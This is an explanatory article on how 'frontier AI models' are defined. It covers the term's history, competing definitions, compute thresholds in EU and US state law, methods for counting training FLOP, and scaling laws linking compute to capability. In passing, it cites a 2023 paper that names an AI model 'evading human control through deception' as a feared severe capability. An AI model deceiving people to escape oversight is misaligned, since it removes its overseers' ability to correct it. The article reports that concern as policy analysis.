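# What "frontier model" means: how the most advanced general-purpose AI systems are defined

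## What the term names and where it came from

"Frontier model" commonly means one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sexton (2026) listed seven in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo that the US think tank Third Way published in May: OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. Such a list goes out of date quickly because developers keep releasing stronger models. Still, which models qualify matters legally because the European Union, California and New York place special duties on companies that develop the most advanced models. The field has no agreed definition. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions are based on capability relative to other models, some on capability combined with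 danger, and some on the amount of computation used in training. They also found critics who dismiss the idea as hype.

### The technical vocabulary

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set by an automatic procedure called training. To train a language model, software cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts the next token. The software then compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions, although nobody programmed any of these tasks separately. Training normally ends before the public uses the model. Each answer then takes further computation, known as inference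 compute.

The unit for all this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Sexton likens the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A FLOP figure for a training run is the total number of operations, not a speed. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would take roughly 3,200 years to complete 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs throughout the debate. Developers therefore spread such work over tens of thousands of chips.

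The long run over general text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then post-train the model. Ravindran and colleagues describe the classic version, which has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes the base model on examples of good answers, then trains a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and finally uses reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. In newer recipes the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training can improve ability at particular tasks as well as shape tone and caution, so the size of the first run does not fully determine what the finished model can do.

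Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The first definitions of "frontier model" build on that concept.

### From a loose phrase to a definition

The phrase is older than its present meaning. In *Frontier AI*, Nerlich (2023) searched news and academic databases and found the first clear uses around 2018, several of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for example, *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In such passages, "frontier" meant cutting-edge and did not imply danger.

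That changed in 2023. In April the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding, and by September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce (Computer Weekly, *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*). Researchers were also writing definitions. Toby Shevlane and colleagues offered one in May, in a paper on testing models for extreme risks. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed standards, registration and possibly licences. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google and Anthropic each published its membership criteria, in the same words, under the title *Frontier Model Forum*.

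Governments followed in November, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at a summit at Bletchley Park. The next summit, in Seoul, produced company pledges, which ministers released on 21 May 2024 through the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Emerging Technology Observatory also provides the full wording under the same title (2024).

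| Text | Standing among other models | Danger as part of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Close to or above the average of the most capable models, and different from other models in scale, design or abilities | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | "Highly capable" | Yes: the model could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety |
| Frontier Model Forum, as published by Google, July 2023 | Must "exceed" the most advanced existing models | No |
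| Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, November 2023 | "Match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models" | Only for narrow AI |
| Seoul commitments, in the copy of the Emerging Technology Observatory, May 2024 | "Match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models | No |

Much of the difference between these definitions comes from small changes in wording. Read literally, the Forum's "exceed" covers only a model that surpasses every existing one, while "match or exceed" also covers a model that equals the best. A reader in 2026 could take "today's" to mean the leading models of November 2023, which many models now surpass. The drafters in Seoul left the word out, so that their standard rises as the leading models improve. They also wrote "models or systems", and a system includes the software around a model, such as its tools and filters.

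The Frontier Model Forum has since relaxed its test. Under the criterion in its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model counts if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A new model therefore doesn't have to beat more recent models, and several companies can qualify at once. The Forum chose this broader criterion to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work.

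### Two ideas under one name

The table contains two separate ideas, that a frontier model is among the best of its time and that it might enable severe harm. The two often coincide, but a model can fit one description without fitting the other.

Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition, even dangerous ones. One example they discuss is a drug-discovery model that researchers set to look for maximally toxic molecules. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They leave such tools out because a model built for one purpose is not a foundation model and more targeted law can deal with it. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune into an equally dangerous specialist would count. The Bletchley signatories, by contrast, included "relevant specific narrow AI" whose capabilities could cause harm.

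In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that no foundation model then in use appeared to have capabilities as severe as those they had in mind, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. A definition that required proven danger would have covered no existing models. They instead defined frontier models as those that "could" have such capabilities, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to qualify. This wording allows a model's high rank to serve as a reason to suspect danger. Some of them would have preferred to leave danger out of the definition and refer to development that aims at "novel and broad AI capabilities", so that a regulator could identify the relevant projects without first judging how harmful the result might be.

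The UK government changed how it explained "frontier AI" within weeks. When it announced its taskforce's new name in September 2023, it explained the term by dangerous capabilities, as Nerlich reports. For the November summit, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it used the "match or exceed" formula and did not mention danger. More recent authors tend to combine the two ideas. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* uses the term for the few general-purpose models that combine great ability with the potential for exceptional harm, such as many deaths at once or a billion dollars in losses.

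Unlike either idea, training compute gives developers a number they can check before training begins. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use foundation models" by their performance at tasks that threaten security or public health. Until the Department of Commerce could write technical conditions, the order used a temporary threshold of more than 10^26 training operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also use compute thresholds. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily stop serving its purpose.

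### Appendix A: the search for a legal definition

Anderljung and colleagues had considered the figure of 10^26 three months before the order. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for binding law, and in Appendix A of their paper they examined how a legislator might make it more precise.

They first set out what such a definition has to achieve. It should cover only models for which there is good reason to suspect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It should also be possible to apply before anyone builds the model, because the rules may govern development as well as release. This favours features of the planned training run, such as data, algorithms and compute, over test results, which are available only after the model is built. Drawing on the legal literature, they add that a definition should cover neither too many models nor too few, that a non-expert should be able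 to apply it precisely and easily, and that it should still work as the technology changes.

The next problem is to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough. An expert regulator could keep a list and revise it as evidence came in. But the list would not settle in advance which training runs the law covers, it could be too rigid for such a fast-moving field, and regulators might keep lengthening it until it overburdened developers. Alternatively, a legislature could prescribe the factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of harm from a model beyond what would happen without it. The authors expect those estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious.

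"Foundation model" also needs a more precise definition. Training data might count as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. By that test, a large archive of web text would qualify, but a set of weather records would not. But "many" and "useful" are still vague. A regulator could instead list types of architecture, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many subjects, and treat any planned model with those features as a foundation model. The paper describes this approach as not fully satisfactory either.

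The next and hardest step is to decide whether a model that does not yet exist could be dangerous. No rigorous method for this existed in 2023, so the paper lists several options without firmly recommending any.

The simplest option is a compute threshold, and the paper gives 10^26 FLOP as an example. Such a threshold is objective, and developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross it because they plan their training runs carefully. It also tracks the ability to pay for compliance, because a run of that size would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computation alone at 2023 prices. The drawback is that better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, so models below the threshold become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, every year. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by formula, much as some sums in US law rise with inflation. As an illustration,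 if algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two.

Another option is to compare new models with ones that have already passed testing. If tests show that model A lacks dangerous capabilities, the law would exempt any model likely to perform worse than A. The regulated group would shrink as more models passed. But it is hard to predict which of two models will be stronger. Model B may use less compute and data than A and still surpass it through a better algorithm or cleaner data, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to tell a trivial difference from a risky one.

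Compute thresholds also leave a gap, because a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further until the combined total crosses it. The authors tentatively suggest minimal conditions on the open release of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those conditions would apply from 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP upwards.

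Since any definition would probably cover too much, they emphasized clear exemptions, for example for every model below 10^26 FLOP, to spare small companies and universities. On the whole, they found none of the approaches fully satisfying. The underlying conflict is that the law is meant to address danger, which tests can reveal only in a finished model, but the rule has to apply before training starts. Of the options in the appendix, compute best meets this timing requirement, but it has no direct connection with danger.

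### Neighbouring terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that authors often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. The differences matter when a rule's scope depends on which term it uses.

"Foundation model" describes how developers make and use a model, regardless of how capable it is. One of Bommasani and colleagues' examples is BERT, a 2018 Google text model. Developers adapted it to a wide range of language tasks, but it is far less capable than today's leading models.

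"General-purpose AI model" is the European Union's legal term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was among the most advanced models in 2020, still fits that description but has not been a frontier model for years. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the European legislation, and described frontier AI as a related but narrower class.

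"Large language model" refers to the material a model works with, which is text. By 2023 the term had begun to fit the leading models only loosely. GPT-4, for example, also accepts images. Most language models are also far from the frontier.

### The objection to the word

Some scholars reject the term altogether. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, calls for people to stop using "frontier AI". Under the heading of hype, Ravindran and colleagues summarise the criticism that the term refers to something hypothetical and draws attention away from the actual harms of AI towards speculation about human extinction. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor. It argues that in American history the image of a frontier, with land open for the taking, gave people permission for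 imperialism and exploitation, and that the same could easily happen with AI.

Others object to who promotes the term. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, complained before the Bletchley summit that the government had let industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich's examples from 2018 count against the claim that OpenAI coined it, but the broader point about industry influence has more support. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and four companies wrote the Forum's definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself lists capture of the regulator by industry among the risks of its proposal. *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, adds that governments announced their initiatives with talk of historic transformation and then delivered mostly voluntary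 pledges and light-touch institutes.

People who keep the term defend it as useful shorthand. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models at a given time, but cautions that governance should extend beyond those models. The Centre for Future Generations likewise argues that policymakers should not neglect older systems when they address the distinctive problems of frontier AI. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* adopts the Seoul definition and simply notes that Helfrich has criticised the term.

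These replies answer the charge of deliberate neglect better than the charge of promotion. As Nerlich observes, the word suggests both pioneering achievement and existential danger. A company that warns the public about its frontier model is therefore also advertising it.

The claim that the dangers are merely hypothetical has weakened since July 2023, when it was fair because even the term's advocates saw no such capabilities in deployed models. By the spring of 2026, Sexton notes, Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because the models were strong in cyber offence and defence. The complaint about misplaced attention does not depend on whether the dangers are hypothetical. AI-enabled discrimination, scams and deepfakes, which Sexton counts among the misuses of non-frontier AI, need no advanced model, so a rule that applies only to frontier models does not address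 them.

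## How training compute is counted

To compare a model with a compute threshold, a developer must calculate the total number of operations used in training, usually in one of two ways. The architecture method calculates the total from the model's design and the amount of text it processes. The hardware method uses the number of chips, how long they ran and what share of their top speed they reached. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and allows companies to use either one, or any other method that is accurate enough.

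### The architecture method

For a large language model, the formula is:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models.)

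Training involves a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass needs two calculations at each layer of the model, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the software needs before it can move to the layer below. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. Updating the parameters adds very little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

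D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the formula gives just over 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula is an approximation. The table that converts tokens into numbers at the start of a model contains parameters but requires no arithmetic, so some developers leave those parameters out of N. The formula also omits some of the operations required by attention, which relates each token to those around it. The number of omitted operations grows with the length of the text, so the Commission recommends the formula only for models that are large relative to the length of their input. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same approximation, attention accounted for about 2% of the operations in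 the main training run. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, as in the estimates *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives.

The unit is a less obvious source of error. Some authors treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the count. Epoch AI counts them as two because chip makers do so when stating the speed of their chips.

### The hardware method

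The other formula needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform each second, according to its manufacturer. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

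Chips fall short of their peak speed because they often wait for data from memory, which has improved more slowly than processing speed, and have to exchange results over a network. Some of the work also can't be divided evenly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30% to 50% of peak as typical for large training runs, but actual figures vary more widely. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that tried to maximise utilisation reached 43% to 52%. The developers of the Beam model reached 21% when training ran steadily, and 18% once they included the slow periods after restarts.

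Outsiders often have to guess the utilisation rate, and a bad guess can severely distort the compute estimate. The Commission's annex includes a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, but the highest token count elsewhere in the annex is 36 trillion. The chips therefore probably ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included work other than training this model.

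### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, allows a comparison because Meta published the figures that both methods need. It has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Many papers round the token count to 15 trillion, as *AdditiveLLM* (2025) does, which lowers the result to about 3.6 × 10^25.

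For the hardware method, the starting point is the roughly 30.8 million H100 hours that Meta reported. Multiplied by 3,600, that is 1.1 × 10^11 seconds of chip time. At 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could have performed at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The estimate then depends on utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
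| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hardware and architecture estimates agree at a utilisation of about 35%. At 40%, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, the hardware estimate is about 16% higher.

A gap of this size is unsurprising because the methods measure slightly different things. The architecture formula counts only the operations the model needs to learn from its tokens. Chip-hours also include time lost to failures and restarts, and may include later stages of training that used other data. A developer who measures utilisation while training runs smoothly and then applies that figure to every hour will get too high a total. Recomputation can add to the difference. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again for the backward pass, and the formula doesn't count these repeated operations. The formula's total is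 also slightly too low because it ignores attention.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, since that avoids assuming a utilisation rate. The choice of method has no legal effect for Llama, because every estimate in the table is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26.

### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which work to count. Before releasing a model, a developer may run experiments that it later abandons, generate artificial training data, combine several models and run many rounds of reinforcement learning.

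The European Union's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, says this includes activities intended to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's annex says more generally that companies should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This rule applies when a company checks whether its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most demanding category. For other models, companies should count only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters.

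Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute includes compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model, according to the archived copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Work | European Commission's annex | California's SB 53 |
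|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No mention |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | No mention |
| Failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research | Need not count if only people's knowledge carries over | No mention |
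| Earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Counts | Counts the original run of a "preceding foundation model"; no mention of merging |
| Training the parent model for distillation | Need not count | No mention |
| Training reward models | Need not count | No mention |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | No mention |
| Recomputation to save memory | Need not count | No mention |
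| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | No mention |

California's law does not specify whether compute used to generate training data counts, and this could decide whether a model qualifies. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run, 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's counting rules, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. Without data generation, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is below it. A regulator could argue that generating the data is part of training because the model learns from it. The developer could reply that the law lists training and modifications, and that generating data is neither.

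The Commission illustrates its rule with a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. But if an experiment with synthetic data fails and the developer discards the results, the compute need not count, because only the researchers learned from it.

Counting exploratory work can raise the total considerably. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a project to build a synthetic training corpus used 16,044 H100 hours, of which about 6,145 went into producing the final corpus and the rest were exploratory. At an assumed utilisation of 20%, the final corpus required about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Including the exploratory hours at the same rate would raise the figure to about 1.1 × 10^22.

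The paper's chip-hours also leave out 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers served as training examples for auxiliary models. A developer that buys data from another company's model can't easily count the operations used to generate it, because the developer doesn't know the model's size. The omission is probably minor here, because even if Gemini used a trillion parameters for every token, generating its 133 million tokens of answers would take less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

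Reinforcement learning also needs a separate calculation because the model generates the text it trains on. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. The compute per training token rises if the developer discards part of the output. If the model generates ten answers of equal length and trains on only one, each token in that answer would require 26 FLOP per parameter (ten times 2, plus 6).

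The rule on distillation leaves more room for avoidance. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large parent model, then use that model to train a much smaller one. The parent's training compute need not count towards the smaller model's total. If the parent is used to generate private training data, the compute for generating it does count, but this is usually a small fraction of the parent's training compute.

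The two laws also count different kinds of operations. The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, and California's law to "integer or floating-point operations". Integer arithmetic works with whole numbers, and chips can use it for some of the same tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that the European law simply say "operations", which would also match the wording of the US executive order of 2023. The Commission's annex treats all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to a less precise number format.

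Companies make these estimates themselves. The Commission asks them to document their methods and assumptions and accepts an error of up to 30%, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at compute rules in three jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United States, and found that none has an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is accurate or whether a company has disclosed every relevant run.

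### A published accounting: Thomson

Few developers publish their calculations in full. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives full calculations for a model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work. The team started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. They trained it further in several stages and applied the Commission's hardware formula to each stage.

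The first stage was continual pre-training, in which the model learned from new documents. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, in which separate language models, running on their own chips, scored the answers, and the authors counted those chips too.

| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
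|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference optimisation, stage 1 | 64 | 6 | 66% | 2.13 × 10^21 |
| Preference optimisation, stage 2 | 64 | 9 | 66% | 3.25 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| Judges, stage 1 | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.80 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
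| Judges, stage 2 | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

All stages ran on Nvidia B200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. For continual pre-training, the calculation is 128 chips × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.85, or 2.50 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, including the judges, accounts for about 44% of the total, so counting only through pre-training would leave out much of the compute.

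Chen and colleagues measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied the results to the large one. The measurements for reinforcement learning varied widely, at 35% plus or minus 16.5 percentage points in the first stage. At a uniform 30% utilisation, the total would fall to about 2.1 × 10^23, less than half the published figure. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, it would be 7.1 × 10^23.

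The 85% for continual pre-training looks too high. Epoch AI considers more than 75% very unlikely even on a single chip, where no network slows the work down. The architecture method, applied to 17 billion active parameters and the 200 billion tokens prepared for this stage, gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a twelfth of the amount in the table, and would mean the chips reached only about 7% of their peak speed. Perhaps the 85% is the share of time the chips were busy, which can be far higher than the share of peak speed they reached. Replacing this one entry with the architecture estimate would halve the total to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

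The authors conclude that Thomson is well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no choice of utilisation could change that. But their total covers only their own training. The Commission's annex also counts the compute behind any model whose parameters a developer uses as a starting point, and here that is much the larger part. *ÜberWeb* lists 36 trillion training tokens for earlier Qwen models. If Qwen3.5-397B processed the same number, its original training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times everything in the table. The combined total of roughly 4.1 × 10^24 would still be below the threshold, though by a factor of less than three instead of more than twenty. (Whether a company that modifies another's model takes on the legal duties for it depends on a separate test, based on one third of the original compute.)

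The table also omits synthetic data, which made up about a third of the text for continual pre-training. This omission matters much less, because a generator with as many active parameters as Thomson would need only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to write that much text, or half a percent of the published total.

### Estimating undisclosed runs

Developers of closed models rarely publish enough information to apply either formula. Epoch AI still estimates the compute used in many of their training runs, and its figures are the usual source for claims about a well-known model's training compute. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3 about 4.6 × 10^26.

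Such estimates often use the hardware method, with some inputs drawn from other sources. If a company doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI may infer them from the company and the year. Training time may come from news reports or comparison with similar runs. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used second-hand reports to roughly estimate the hardware and how long it ran.

When even those details are scarce, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It collects models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. To check the curves, it leaves out some of the results and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It may also combine the estimates with what it knows about the developer's chips. Because algorithms keep improving,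 the comparison works best among models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Each entry in Epoch AI's database has one of three confidence levels, which describe a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate that lacks only the utilisation rate normally counts as confident. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry. Taken at face value, that label means GPT-4 could have used between about 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both the European and the Californian threshold. The uncertainty about its compute may be smaller, because the label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, size and training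 data.

Grok 3's estimated training compute is 4.6 times California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The true figure would still be above the threshold if the estimate were 3 times too high, but not if it were 10 times too high.

Epoch AI's totals also don't follow either law's rules exactly. They include the training of any base model that a developer built on, but list fine-tuning compute in a separate column. That made little difference when fine-tuning was a small final step, but for a model trained like Thomson, the total could leave out a substantial share of the developer's own training.

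There seem to be no comparable estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their developers have not published the parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours that the two formulas require. The benchmark method has also become less suitable. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top, so once models approach full marks, a tiny difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in compute. Intensive post-training can also raise scores with little extra compute. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Thomson averaged 78.5, against 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from and 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. An estimate based on a curve for older models would probably greatly overstate the compute used to produce that improvement.

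Even an accurate compute estimate based on benchmark scores is of limited use for judging how well compute predicts capability, because the estimate already relies on that relationship. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude such estimates from studies of compute and performance. *Please Report Your Compute* summarises Epoch AI's opinion piece for the *Communications of the ACM*, in which it asks developers to disclose their training compute.

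## How well training compute predicts capability

Training compute can identify frontier models only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. The main evidence that they are comes from scaling laws, regularities researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's training compute to its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, ideally text that it did not see in training.

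In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and that some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The relationship is a power law, commonly written as:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants k and α to their experiments. Multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the removable loss by the same proportion. Results that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 imply an α of about 0.15, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Ten times as much compute then cuts the removable loss by about 30%, and a hundred times as much roughly halves it.

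Developers can therefore fit a curve to small training runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. But the curve's constants apply to only one training method, and a better algorithm or cleaner data changes them. The formula also predicts only loss, while lawmakers care about what a frontier model can do.

### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in detail for using compute as a regulatory metric. They say its most important property, and perhaps its most controversial, is that it correlates with loss, capability and risk.

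They also argue for compute on practical grounds. It is a single number that is easy to calculate and doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so can have precautions such as protection against theft in place during the run. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much less useful, but with a fixed training method, using less compute produces a weaker model.

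Outsiders can also, in principle, check a developer's training compute figure. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. So far, though, regulators rely on what developers report.

Finally, training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a fairly optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies. This protection weakens with time, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. If that continued for six years, the $70 million run would cost just under $10 million.

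### From compute to loss to capability to risk

Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is perfect. For example, if each correlation were 0.9 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73.

How much risk a capable model poses also depends on other factors, including how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with failures. Capability itself improves unevenly as loss falls. On a few tasks, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, it solves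 about 11% of such problems at 80% accuracy per step and about 60% at 95%.

Better evidence on this connection came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and below 0.8 OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki acknowledged that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, so loss can show that a model is improving without showing which abilities it is about to gain.

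Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

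| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
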